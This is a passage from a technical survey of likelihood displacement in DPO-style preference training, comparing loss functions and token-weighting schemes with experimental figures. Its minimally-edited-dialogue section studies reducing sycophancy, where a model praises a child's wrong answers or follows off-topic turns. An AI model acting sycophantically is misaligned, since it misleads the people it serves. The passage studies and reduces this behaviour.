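The model had thus become much more certain of its first choices. This agrees with the squeezing effect but is only indirect evidence for it. Each first choice follows the words of the preferred response, so together the first choices do not form a response that the model would write. They can also change during training, so the rise does not prove that the initially most likely tokens gained the probability. Any process that makes the predictions more certain would raise this sum.

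Ren and Sutherland also tested the explanation by making the dispreferred responses likelier before DPO began. They fine-tuned one model on the preferred responses only and another on both. With the second model, the log-probabilities of the other responses fell more slowly during DPO, and that of the first choices dropped sharply at the start. Before DPO, ChatGPT preferred the second model's answers in 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred them in 69% and Claude 3 in 60%. The result supports the idea that unlikely dispreferred responses are harmful, although fine-tuning on twice as many responses may have had other benefits. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* also attributes squeezing to dispreferred responses that are already unlikely.

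This account predicts less displacement for very similar pairs. A near-copy of a likely response is usually fairly likely itself, so pushing it down should cause little squeezing. The exception is when the changed word has very low probability under the model, as with an obvious error inserted into a correct answer. Squeezing and similarity between the responses are therefore best treated as separate causes of displacement.

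### Collapse onto a single unlikely token

The probability can also move to a token to which the model had given almost no probability. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi et al., 2026) trained Llama-2-7B to rank lists of four responses about driving decisions. On 600 new lists, the model ranked the best response first 99.5% of the time. But when it generated answers, almost all of them degenerated into repetitions of "textt", a meaningless token in its vocabulary. That token had gained 89% of the probability that other tokens had lost.

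They trace the collapse to a shift in the final hidden embedding, which the model multiplies by its output vectors. During training, this embedding moved by nearly the same vector at every position, for every prompt, and in both preferred and dispreferred responses. They call this shared movement the common-mode offset. Adding it to an untrained copy of the model lowered the average log-probability per token of both kinds of response by 15 to 65, but changed the difference between them by no more than 2.7. A loss that depends only on the difference therefore does little to limit the offset.

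The offset raises the logits of tokens whose output vectors point in the same direction. A token becomes the model's new first choice if the offset raises its logit by more than the original first choice's lead over it. In several models, the tokens that did so were rare fragments with unusually long output vectors. Their log-probabilities in the original model were typically 17 to 39 units below that of its first choice, so the collapse differs from squeezing, which favors tokens that are already likely.

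Li and colleagues support this explanation with direct interventions, which are much stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation between two training curves. Adding the offset to the untrained model made it repeat the same token on every test prompt, while random vectors of the same length had no such effect. In the collapsed model, subtracting half of the offset's contribution to the logits reduced the share of degenerate answers on 60 prompts from 100% to 0%.

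The collapse occurred in 14 of the 17 base models they trained, but their loss differs from DPO's in that it averages the log-probability over the tokens of each response and uses no reference model. The table compares this loss with ordinary DPO and with SimPO, which also averages over tokens but has a smaller target difference between the two responses. All three runs started from Llama-2-7B, used the same UltraFeedback pairs and trained small sets of added weights.

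| Loss | Difference per token at which the push has nearly stopped | Length of the offset | Degenerate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 42 | 84 | 99% |
| SimPO | 2.4 | 114 | 0.7% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.3 | 14 | 3% |

DPO did not collapse even with three times as much training, and a reward model scored its answers higher than the base model's on about two thirds of prompts. By the count of degenerate answers, SimPO did not collapse in this run either, but its answers became strings of unrelated words, which that count does not detect. When Li and colleagues trained all of the SimPO model's weights for three times as long, 80% of its answers degenerated.

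Adding a reference model to the per-token loss did not prevent the collapse, so the reference model is not what protects DPO. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the second column. The gradient of a logistic loss nearly vanishes once β times the margin reaches 5, which is a margin of 50 when β = 0.1. DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole response, and responses in these runs averaged 182 tokens, so an average of only about 0.3 per token is enough to reach that margin.

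They did not compare similar pairs with dissimilar ones, but their formula suggests that DPO would be less well protected when responses are short. For responses of ten tokens, the required difference would be 5 per token, more than for SimPO. Two long responses that differ in a single word may have a similar problem. Their margin has to come from that word and the later tokens whose predictions depend on it, so DPO could keep pushing on those few tokens long after an average over 182 tokens would suggest it had stopped.

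## Loss functions that protect the preferred response

DPO gives the two response gradients equal weight, so its training steps follow g_w − g_l. Other losses can weight them unequally. Let d_w be the weight a loss puts on the preferred response and d_l the weight it puts on the dispreferred one, so that a step moves the parameters along d_w·g_w − d_l·g_l. Yuan and colleagues showed that a small step then raises the probability of y_w if

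g_w·g_l < (d_w/d_l) |g_w|²,

and lowers the probability of y_l if

g_w·g_l < (d_l/d_w) |g_l|².

When the weights are equal, these are the conditions for DPO. Most remedies for likelihood displacement increase the ratio d_w/d_l, which makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder.

### How much extra weight is enough

In an earlier example, |g_w|² was 1, |g_l|² was 1.5 and g_w·g_l was 1.1, and the preferred response lost probability under DPO. The table shows the results for the same pair at different ratios of the weights. The changes in the table are multiples of η·d_l, which for DPO is the factor C.

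| d_w/d_l | Δ log π(y_w) | Δ log π(y_l) | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −0.10 | −0.40 | +0.30 |
| 1.1 | 0 | −0.29 | +0.29 |
| 1.22 | +0.12 | −0.16 | +0.28 |
| 1.36 | +0.26 | 0 | +0.26 |
| 2 | +0.90 | +0.70 | +0.20 |
| 5 | +3.90 | +4.00 | −0.10 |

The preferred response gains probability when d_w/d_l is above 1.1, but the dispreferred response loses probability only when the ratio is below 1.36. Above 4, the margin between them shrinks, so too much extra weight on the preferred response can undo the preference that the model should learn from the pair. A small DPO step on one pair cannot shrink the margin.

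Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, define the disentanglement band as the range of weight ratios (the weight on y_w divided by the weight on y_l) in which y_w rises and y_l falls. If the cosine c between the gradients is positive, the band runs from c·|g_l|/|g_w| to |g_l|/(c·|g_w|). Its upper end is four times its lower end when c is 0.5, but only 1.23 times when c is 0.9 and 1.02 times when c is 0.99. For two nearly identical responses, the weight ratio has to stay within about 1% of |g_l|/|g_w|, and the gradient lengths change during training. Both responses lose probability if the weight ratio is below the band, and both gain if it is above.

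Yuan and colleagues propose a way to stay inside the band by dividing each gradient by its own length:

Δθ = C (g_w/|g_w| − g_l/|g_l|).

This sets d_w/d_l to |g_l|/|g_w|, which is 1.22 in the example. The log-probability of y_w then changes by C|g_w|(1 − c) and that of y_l by −C|g_l|(1 − c), so to first order y_w cannot become less likely and y_l cannot become more likely. But at a cosine of 0.99, y_w gains only 1% of what it would gain if the gradients were perpendicular. The method therefore prevents displacement on a single pair, but learning is still slow. It also needs the length of each response's gradient separately, whereas DPO can compute one combined gradient for a whole batch. Yuan and colleagues present it as a potential design, not a tested method.

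Some losses change the ratio as a side effect. SimPO, which averages log-probabilities over tokens, has a ratio of |y_l|/|y_w|, where |y| is the number of tokens. This helps when the dispreferred response is longer, but two responses that differ in one word have almost the same length, so the ratio stays near 1.

The SPPO loss pulls each log-probability towards its own target. In the simplified form that Yuan and colleagues analyze, its ratio is (1/β − log π(y_w))/(1/β + log π(y_l)). If 1/β is 1,000 and both log-probabilities are −100, the ratio is 1.22. In their runs on Reddit summaries, SPPO, unlike DPO, raised the log-probability of the preferred response while lowering that of the dispreferred one. They did not sort the summary pairs by similarity.

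### Extra weight on the preferred response

The most direct remedy adds the supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred response:

loss = DPO loss − α log π(y_w).

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, call this DPO+NLL, where NLL stands for negative log-likelihood. The new term leaves d_l unchanged and adds α to d_w, so

d_w/d_l = 1 + α/(β · σ(−β · margin)).

With the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the ratio starts at 21 and grows as the sigmoid weight shrinks, reaching about 212 at a margin of 30. No fixed α keeps the example pair inside the band at both points, because α would have to lie between 0.005 and 0.018 at the start of training and between about 0.0005 and 0.0017 at a margin of 30.

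Cho and colleagues object that a large α lets the supervised term dominate and pull the model away from the reference model. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 passes, far more than usual, to make the effects visible. DPO+NLL pushed the probability of preferred responses towards 1 and of dispreferred responses towards 0. When asked to solve X² + 3 = 12, the model wrote a long chain of meaningless fractions.

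They also plot the loss against the two response probabilities and conclude that α = 0.01 and α = 0.1 do not correct DPO. This plot has the same weakness as the gradient field of Feng and colleagues, because its shape depends on the choice of variables. In the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, α = 0.1 already triples the weight on y_w at the start of training.

In shorter training, the extra term raises the log-probability of y_w, as intended. Yuan and colleagues tested three losses with such a term, CPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF, on the summary pairs, and all three raised it consistently.

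DPO-Positive, the loss that Pal and colleagues designed, adds a penalty only when y_w has become less likely than under the reference model. As Cho and colleagues give it, the formula is

loss = −log σ( β [log ρ_w − log ρ_l − λ · max(0, −log ρ_w)] ).

While ρ_w is above 1, the penalty is zero and d_w/d_l is 1, as in DPO. When ρ_w drops below 1, d_w/d_l jumps to 1 + λ, which is 6 for the usual λ of 5. In the example, y_w would lose 0.1 per step while above its reference probability and gain 4.9 per step while below it. Its probability would therefore stay near its starting value, which stops displacement but teaches the model little about writing the preferred response.

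Results can be better on ordinary data. Yuan and colleagues found that DPO-Positive raised the log-probability of the preferred responses on the summaries, and Cho and colleagues found the same on UltraFeedback. Neither team compared similar pairs with dissimilar ones.

### Less weight on the dispreferred response

A loss can also raise d_w/d_l by weakening the push against y_l. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the dispreferred log-ratio by a number f between 0 and 1:

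loss = −log σ( β [log ρ_w − f · log ρ_l] ).

The ratio of the weights then stays at 1/f throughout training, unless one deliberately varies f. For the example pair, f must be between 0.73 and 0.91.

Unlike DPO's loss, this one rises when both responses lose probability equally. If both log-probabilities fall by 20 and f is 0.95, the expression in square brackets drops by 1. An f above 1 reverses the effect, so the model can lower its loss by making both responses less likely. When Yang and colleagues tried f = 1.05 on Llama 3 8B, the model soon produced unreadable text.

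The DPO-Shift paper motivates its method with similar pairs and gives examples from UltraFeedback. In one, both responses are "Female." DPO learns nothing from two identical responses because g_w − g_l is zero. DPO-Shift moves the parameters along (1 − f)·g, where g is the gradient of the shared response, so it makes that response more likely even though the pair contains no preference. Any loss with d_w greater than d_l does the same.

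Yang and colleagues prove a theorem comparing one step of DPO-Shift with one step of DPO. The change in log π(y_w) differs by an amount proportional to (1 − f)·g_w·g_l, so DPO-Shift improves on DPO here only if the inner product g_w·g_l is positive. The change in the margin differs by an amount proportional to (1 − f)(g_w·g_l − |g_l|²), which is usually negative. On the UltraFeedback test set, using a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B before DPO, they found that the inner product was positive for 71.4% of pairs and smaller than |g_l|² for 81.7%. Weakening the push against y_l would therefore not help y_w in more than a quarter of the pairs. They suggest choosing a separate f for each pair according to the sign of its inner product, but leave this to future work.

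After training on UltraFeedback with f = 0.95, DPO-Shift gave the preferred test responses a perplexity of 4.5, against 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so DPO-Shift made a typical token about four times as likely. The models' own answers did not show a similar improvement. With the same f, Llama 3 8B scored 6.44 on MT-Bench with DPO-Shift and 6.51 with DPO, while Qwen 2 7B scored 6.88 with either method. Across 16 settings of f, including some that changed it during training, DPO-Shift beat DPO in seven with Llama and three with Qwen. Its best scores were 6.74 with Llama and 7.04 with Qwen.

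DPO-Shift did better in a separate win-rate test when f was close to 1. But the judge in that test was also given the dataset's reference answer and rewarded closeness to it, which favors a method that raises the probability of preferred responses. The experiments used all pairs in UltraFeedback and in Capybara, another ordinary preference dataset, so they do not show how well the method works on similar pairs.

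Cho and colleagues limit the push on y_l in a different way. Their Bounded DPO replaces the model's probability for the dispreferred response with a mixture of the trained and reference models. In terms of the probability ratios, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β [log ρ_w − log(1 − λ + λρ_l)] ).

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the trained model's share of the mixture. With λ = 0.5, the term for y_l can contribute at most log 2, or 0.69, to the expression in brackets, however unlikely y_l becomes, so a larger margin has to come from y_w.

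This also puts a lower bound on the probability of the preferred response. The expression in brackets starts at zero, so if the loss on a pair never rises above its starting value, log ρ_w must be at least log(1 − λ + λρ_l). That means ρ_w is at least 1 − λ. With λ = 0.5, the preferred response keeps at least half of its reference probability. The guarantee covers training on a single pair but not on many, because the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises.

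Cho and colleagues justify the method partly by the factor 1/π(y_l) in DPO's derivative, which cancels when one calculates the change in the parameters. But Bounded DPO also changes the weights in the parameters, with

d_w/d_l = 1 + (1 − λ)/(λρ_l).

For λ = 0.5, the ratio starts at 2 and rises as y_l loses probability. In the example pair, a ratio of 2 makes both responses more likely at first. As y_l gains probability, the ratio falls, reaching 1.36 when y_l is 2.75 times as probable as under the reference model. If the gradients stayed the same, y_l's probability would settle there while y_w's kept rising. For gradients of equal length with a cosine of 0.95, y_l's probability would settle at 19 times its reference value, which would be a serious problem if the dispreferred response were harmful.

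The published tests did not include a case like this. In a toy comparison, Cho and colleagues trained a small network on four prompts with four possible responses each. For each prompt, one response was preferred, one was dispreferred and two did not appear in the data. DPO and DPO-Positive mainly suppressed the dispreferred responses and let some of the unseen ones gain probability, most clearly on two of the prompts. On one prompt, DPO-Positive barely changed the preferred response's probability. Bounded DPO and DPO+NLL raised the probability of the preferred responses, as intended.

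The next table gives their results with Qwen2.5 models. The first column comes from the run with 100 passes and shows the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The other columns come from ordinary training runs. IFEval checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

| Loss | KL divergence, 0.5B | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
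|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 372 | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO-Positive | 240 | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO+NLL | 347 | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| Bounded DPO (λ = 0.5) | 177 | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded DPO had the best result in every column, and training took nearly the same time with all four losses. But the differences in benchmark scores are small, and each figure comes from a single run. On IFEval's strictest measure, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 2.6 points higher with Bounded DPO than with DPO, a difference of 14 out of 541 prompts. The training data were UltraFeedback and UltraInteract, a dataset for reasoning tasks, and the response pairs were not selected for similarity.

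### Weights that change during training

Since the band moves as the gradients change, a loss might do better if its weights also respond to training so far. Chen, Wu and colleagues calculated d_w and d_l for many existing losses to see how these weights respond. They distinguish losses that depend on a margin, such as DPO, from losses with a separate term for each response. Other researchers derived two losses of the second kind, DIL-BCE and DIL-UKL, from imitation learning. DIL-BCE has d_w = σ(−log ρ_w) and d_l = σ(log ρ_l), while DIL-UKL has d_w = 1 and d_l = ρ_l.

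The table shows the ratio d_w/d_l when the probability of y_w is still at its reference value and that of y_l is 100%, 50% or 10% of its reference value.

| Loss | ρ_l = 1 | ρ_l = 0.5 | ρ_l = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| DPO+NLL, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 21 | 22 | 24 |
| Bounded DPO, λ = 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| DIL-BCE | 1 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| DIL-UKL | 1 | 2 | 10 |

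DIL-BCE and DIL-UKL do not protect the preferred response in the first step because their ratio starts at 1, like DPO's. In the example pair, both responses would initially lose probability. Under DIL-UKL, y_w's probability would begin to recover once y_l had lost 9% of its reference probability. This fits a remark by Chen, Wu and colleagues that training may enter the desired regime only after an early stage. In their comparison on Mistral 7B, DPO lowered the probability of both preferred and dispreferred responses, while DIL-BCE lowered only that of the dispreferred ones.

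Losses with separate terms are called disentangled, but the name describes only their weights. The two gradients still overlap as much as before, so a similar pair still restricts what training can achieve. If the gradients in the example stayed the same, DIL-UKL would stop lowering the probability of y_l at 73% of its reference value, because the ratio would then have reached the top of the band. For gradients of equal length with a cosine of 0.95, it would stop at 95%.

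Their own method, reward calibration, rescales the gradients of the two responses without changing the value of the loss. It adjusts the scaling during training to keep the ratio inside the band, and it can be added to an existing loss such as DPO. They report that, across several losses and model sizes, the probability of y_w often rose or held steady while that of y_l fell, and that benchmark results improved in several settings. The comparisons did not vary how similar the paired responses were. The rescaling also cannot widen the band, so nearly identical responses would still separate slowly.

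*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* controls the joint movement of the two responses with a penalty:

penalty = λ · ( log [ (p_w + p_l) / (p_w,ref + p_l,ref) ] )².

Here p_w and p_l are the geometric mean per-token probabilities of the two responses, and "ref" marks the same quantities under the reference model. The penalty is zero when the sum of p_w and p_l has not changed. It raises both probabilities if the sum has fallen and lowers both if it has risen. A plain likelihood term would raise the probability of y_w in either case.

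This joint push acts strongly on similar pairs. If both gradients have length 1 and a cosine of 0.95, a step along g_w + g_l raises each log-probability by 1.95 times the step size, whereas a DPO step raises log π(y_w) by only 0.05 times the step size. A small correction is therefore enough to reverse a fall in both log-probabilities, but it does little to separate the two responses faster.

The strength of the correction depends on λ, especially for long responses. If two 200-token responses each lose 10 units of log-probability, p_w and p_l fall by only 5% and the penalty is 0.0025λ. The sum is also not the true probability of the two responses, so probability can still move to other responses while the sum stays constant.

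In training on UltraFeedback, adding the penalty to DPO kept the likelihood of the preferred responses about the same. Adding it to SimPO changed their likelihood little but made the dispreferred responses much less likely. With ordinary DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the log-probability of most tokens changed by less than 2.5, but that of the worst token in a response typically fell by about 10. The penalty acted mainly on these outlier tokens and greatly reduced their falls.

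For that model, the paper reports relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9% on general benchmarks. Unlike ordinary DPO, the version for DPO also averages log-probabilities over the length of each response, so some of its benefit may come from the averaging. SimPO already does this, so it gives a cleaner test of the penalty. The paper discusses textual and embedding similarity as possible causes of displacement, but its training curves are for UltraFeedback as a whole.

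The work of Pipano and colleagues from February 2026 starts from the penalty for leaving the reference model. Standard DPO uses the KL divergence, which belongs to a larger family called f-divergences. Each member has its own function f, and changing f replaces log ρ in the DPO loss with f′(ρ), the derivative of f. The ratio of the weights becomes

d_w/d_l = ρ_w f″(ρ_w) / (ρ_l f″(ρ_l)).

For the KL divergence, this ratio is always 1. Adding t²/2 to the KL function, t log t, changes the ratio to (1 + ρ_w)/(1 + ρ_l). That gives 1.82 when ρ_w is 1 and ρ_l is 0.1, but only 1.09 when they have fallen to 0.1 and 0.01. The protection fades once both responses have lost most of their probability, and it would again be too weak for the example pair. Pipano and colleagues extend DPO to nonconvex functions f to look for versions that resist displacement.

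### When the preferred response should not rise

All these losses assume that training should raise, or at least not lower, the probability of the preferred response. This assumption can be wrong if the model already writes better answers. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, give the example of a dataset whose preferred responses deserve 8 out of 10 and whose dispreferred ones deserve 6. A model that usually scores 9 could get worse by imitating the preferred responses. They estimate that about 80% of the preferred responses in UltraFeedback came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, based on the models' rankings in human comparisons. Many of the experiments above trained models on this dataset.

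Their reply is to choose the loss according to the quality of the data. They propose two versions of Anchored Preference Optimization (APO):

APO-zero loss = −σ(β log ρ_w) + σ(β log ρ_l),

APO-down loss = σ(β log ρ_w) − σ(β log ρ_w − β log ρ_l).

APO-zero is for preferred responses that are better than the model's own. One term favors a higher ρ_w, and another favors a lower ρ_l. APO-down is for preferred responses that are worse than the model's own. It favors lowering the probability of both responses, and lowering that of y_l more.

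Similar pairs may not move in the intended direction. APO-zero's two weights are equal at the start, so its first step has the same direction as DPO's. The weight on y_l shrinks as log ρ_l moves away from zero, but slowly if β is small. With β = 0.1 and fixed gradients, y_w in the example would lose about one unit of log-probability, and y_l about six, before y_w began to recover. In APO-down, the weight on y_w starts at zero, so the first step comes only from the y_l term. For the example pair, this step lowers the log-probability of y_w by 1.1 times the step size and that of y_l by 1.5 times, so the two fall by similar amounts.

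D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets and tracked the probability ratios of both responses on 100 held-out pairs from each. APO-zero always left both responses with the highest ratios, and APO-down left both with the lowest. DPO first behaved like APO-zero and later like APO-down. Protecting y_w more thus also left y_l more probable, as expected from the general condition when the gradients overlap.

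The dataset with UltraFeedback's original responses is the most relevant for testing the objection, because weaker models wrote most of its preferred responses. The table shows how much each method changed the model's scores. MixEval-Hard contains difficult questions with known answers. Its two columns give averages over 18 checkpoints, the copies of the model saved after each pass through the data. The AlpacaEval figures are averages over the two checkpoints that did best on MixEval-Hard.

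| Method | MixEval-Hard, June 2024 | MixEval-Hard, August 2024 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on y_w | −1.63 | +0.42 | −22.29 |
| DPO | −0.74 | +2.85 | +2.94 |
| APO-zero | −1.99 | +1.26 | −2.42 |
| APO-down | +0.64 | +3.52 | +2.40 |

Supervised fine-tuning and APO-zero, the two methods meant to raise the probability of the preferred responses, did worse than the other two on all three measures. APO-down had the best averages on both versions of MixEval-Hard, but DPO was slightly ahead on AlpacaEval. These results come from one model and one dataset, but they agree with the objection that a loss can protect y_w and still produce a worse model.

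APO is also the only method here that was tested on pairs designed to be similar. A stronger model revised the answers of the model being trained to create these pairs, and APO-zero did better than DPO on them. Chen, Wu and colleagues, whose method aims to preserve y_w, concede that preserving it is not always best. Some preferred responses in a dataset may also be better than the model's own while others are worse. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues therefore suggest scoring each pair with a reward model before training to choose which APO loss to use for it, but they had not yet tried this.

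## Giving more weight to the tokens that differ

The losses in the previous section weight each response as a whole. When two responses differ in only a few words, a more precise remedy keeps the pair but gives each token its own weight, so that tokens which do not carry the preference affect the update less. The margin becomes

weighted margin = Σ u_t · log ρ_w,t − Σ v_t · log ρ_l,t.

Here ρ_w,t and ρ_l,t are the probability ratios of the token at position t in the preferred and the dispreferred response, and u_t and v_t are that token's weights. In DPO every weight is 1. A weight of 0 masks the token. The model still uses a masked token as context when it predicts later ones, but the token's own log-probability no longer contributes to the loss or its gradient.

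### What a mask changes after a one-word difference

In the toy model, the one word that differs between the two responses adds 1C to the log-probability of y_w and subtracts 1C from that of y_l. Each shared token after that word has probability 0.9 in y_w and 0.7 in y_l. The table shows one training step with 50 such tokens. Its last three columns use unweighted log-probabilities.

| Weight of shared tokens in y_w | Weight of shared tokens in y_l | Δ log π(y_w) | Δ log π(y_l) | Change in margin |
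|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.0C | −7.0C | +6.0C |
| 0 | 0 | +1.0C | −1.0C | +2.0C |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.5C | −2.5C | +3.0C |
| 1 | 0 | +2.0C | +2.0C | 0 |

Masking the shared tokens in both responses leaves only the effect of the differing word, so y_w gains probability however long the shared ending is. Halving the shared tokens' weights in y_l alone is also enough here. Setting them to zero in y_l alone leaves nothing to counteract the push towards the shared tokens in y_w, so that push also raises their probability after the wrong word. Both responses then gain equally and the model learns no preference between them, although the weighted margin in the loss still grows by 3.0C.

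Weighting the tokens in only one response also affects the opening that both responses share. In standard DPO, the gradients from this opening cancel exactly. If its tokens have weight 1 in y_w and 0.5 in y_l, half of the gradient that makes them more likely remains, which amounts to a little extra supervised fine-tuning on the opening.

Masked tokens also stop contributing to the margin that sets the sigmoid weight. In the first row of the table, two thirds of the growth in the margin comes from the shared tokens. If those are masked in both responses, the differing word has to supply all of it. At β = 0.1, the sigmoid weight falls to 0.05 only at a margin of 30, and a single word would have to shift the odds by a factor of about ten trillion to reach that. A larger β may suit heavily masked pairs better, because the sigmoid weight would shrink at a smaller margin.

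Saini and colleagues point out that a mask removes only a token's direct contribution. In a real network, the token's probability can therefore still change through shared parameters.

### Choosing the tokens

Yuan and colleagues suggested Sparse Preference Optimization, which uses a mask with a sparsity penalty to favour keeping only a few tokens. Like their normalized gradients, they present it as a possible remedy. SparsePO, a separate method from 2024, learns sparse masks during training. Saini and colleagues compared SparsePO with DPO on AlpacaEval 2. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SparsePO had a length-controlled win rate of 51.4%, against 50.4% for DPO. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rates were 51.1% and 49.7%.

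Other methods replace the learned mask with a rule, and different rules can give more weight to different tokens. Suppose the preferred response is "Paris is in France, not Spain" and the dispreferred one is "Paris is in Spain, not France". Both contain the same words, but swapping the two countries makes the second response false.

Ambiguity Awareness Optimization (AAO), published in November 2025, compares tokens by their input embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before it uses any context. It gives a lower weight to any token with a close match anywhere in the other response. In the example, every token has a perfect match, so "France" and "Spain" get no more weight than "is". Dutulescu and colleagues raise the same objection with an arithmetic example where a wrong "2" counts as shared because the correct solution has a 2 somewhere else.

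Comparing the two texts in order avoids this mistake. *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) finds the longest stretch of text that both responses contain, then repeats the search on either side of it. In the example, it would match "Paris is in" and ", not", leaving the country names as the difference. In the dispreferred response, it gives differing tokens a weight of 2 and shared tokens a weight of 0.5. All tokens in the preferred response keep a weight of 1.

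Even when a text comparison aligns two responses correctly, a word that appears in both can be right in one and wrong in the other. Suppose one response says "The dose is 5 mg, which is safe" and the other says "The dose is 500 mg, which is safe". Calling the dose safe is true in the first and dangerous in the second, but the comparison would give "safe" less weight in both because the word matches.

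Saini and colleagues count tokens in 4,000 training pairs and mask every token type that makes up more than 0.2% of the text, in both responses. This gives the list of about 50 frequent tokens mentioned earlier. The rule takes very little computation and doesn't compare the two responses, but it fits the one-word example poorly. In "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement", a mask they built for Llama 3 would cover "a", "on" and the full stop, and leave most of the shared ending in the loss.

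Frequent tokens can also be the ones that matter. For Qwen2.5, the same procedure produced a mask that includes the digits 0 to 5. If two solutions differ only in whether the answer is 4 or 5, the mask removes the only token that distinguishes them.

Saini and colleagues tested how much information frequent tokens carry about the preference by having a reward model judge edited versions of responses from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward model agreed with the human labels 67.8% of the time on complete responses, but only 51.7% of the time, close to chance, when given just the frequent tokens. Removing the frequent tokens lowered agreement to 61.4%, while removing an equal number of random tokens lowered it further, to 56.7%. Frequent tokens thus carry little information about the preference by themselves, although deleting tokens leaves broken text unlike the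 reward model's normal input.

### Minimally edited dialogue

Of the methods that weight tokens within the margin, TD-DPO was tested in the setting closest to the problem of similar pairs. Lai and colleagues wanted to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with a user's mistakes, in Chinese-language dialogues that help autistic children practise conversation. When a child gives a wrong answer or changes the subject, the model should neither praise the answer nor follow the new topic. To make each pair, the researchers had GPT-4.1 change a model's reply from sycophantic to non-sycophantic, or the reverse, with as few edits as possible.

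They trained on 912 of these pairs and tested on 182 separate dialogues. The replies were only about 13 to 17 characters long, so a small edit could change much of the text. The two responses in each training pair were only 37% similar on average, measured by edit distance. The pairs are therefore less similar than "minimal edit" suggests, and most differ more than two long sentences with one word changed.

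An expert in autism intervention judged how often each trained model avoided sycophancy. The rate rose from 79.7% with DPO to 89.0% with TD-DPO for a Chinese version of Llama 3 8B, from 81.3% to 90.7% for Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, and from 87.9% to 92.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The next table shows the Qwen result alongside signs of damage to the model's language. The last column gives the negative log-likelihood of reference responses on a separate test set of ordinary dialogues. Lower values mean the responses are more probable.

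| Training | Non-sycophantic replies | Replies of 30 or more tokens | Repeated four-word sequences | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 57.1% | 2.2% | 0.98% | 2.25 |
| DPO | 87.9% | 10.4% | 4.13% | 2.71 |
| SimPO | 79.1% | 1.1% | 0.36% | 2.28 |
| TD-DPO | 92.9% | 0.55% | 0.33% | 2.51 |

DPO made long and repetitive replies more common, whereas TD-DPO made them rarer than they were before preference training. But TD-DPO still lowered the probability of the reference responses from its level after fine-tuning. SimPO preserved that probability better but removed less sycophancy.

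Lai and colleagues also measured how far training moved each token's log-probability from its value in the fine-tuned model. DPO and TD-DPO shifted the differing tokens by almost the same amounts, but DPO shifted the shared tokens more. This is direct evidence that the weights reduce unwanted changes in shared text. DPO also lowered the probability that the model would stop at the end of a reference reply, which may explain the long outputs. The token that ends a reply normally appears in both responses after they diverge, so its probability can fall in the same way as that of any other shared ending.

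Moderate weights worked best. Performance dropped when the weight on shared tokens approached zero, and Lai and colleagues suggest that shared tokens act as anchors that stabilise training. Another possible reason, shown in the last row of the toy example, is that giving shared tokens zero weight in only one response lets both responses become more probable. That would not explain their report that masking shared tokens completely in both responses supports the same conclusion. They also found that weighting only the dispreferred response worked better than weighting only the preferred one or weighting both.

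If the weights help because the paired responses are similar, they should help less when the responses are less similar. The team made another set of pairs without asking for minimal edits. With GPT-4.1 as judge, TD-DPO beat DPO by 5.5 percentage points on the original pairs and by 3.8 on the less constrained ones. The benefit shrank as expected, but with 182 test dialogues, the two gaps correspond to ten replies and seven.

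### Weights on ordinary preference data

Saini and colleagues tested their frequency mask on pairs that were not designed to be similar. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they sampled five responses from the model to be trained, scored them with a reward model, and paired the best with the worst. With the mask, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 50.4% to 53.1% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 49.7% to 52.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. MT-Bench scores rose from 7.66 to 7.89 for Llama and from 8.43 to 8.53 for Qwen.

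The gain depended heavily on the size of the mask. On Llama, masking about 25 of the most frequent token types gave a win rate of 48.2% and masking about 100 gave 42.7%, both worse than no mask. If frequent tokens were only noise, a smaller mask should bring a smaller benefit, not a loss. Masking 50 randomly chosen types had almost no effect, but this is a weak control because 50 random types from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 cover hardly any text, while the 50 most frequent cover more than a third.

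Text matches and frequencies only approximate how much training against one token also lowers the probability of the preferred response. In GAW-PO, released in October 2026, Dutulescu and colleagues instead base the weights on the gradient scores described earlier, which take context into account. The weights apply only to the dispreferred response and stay fixed during training.

They trained the same Olmo 3 model on the pairs they had scored and tested it on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, programming and general knowledge. GAW-PO averaged 42.0, DPO 41.0 and AAO 40.5. AAO may have been at a disadvantage, because they fixed two thresholds that the original method learns.

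A larger problem with the comparison is that GAW-PO used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, five times the rate for DPO. When both methods used the higher rate, they performed similarly except at small values of β, which let the model move further from the reference model. DPO did best at about β = 0.02 and lost almost all its ability at 0.002, where GAW-PO reached its best average, 47.8. No DPO run at the higher rate matched that score, but DPO with a lower learning rate might also have kept its ability at a small β.

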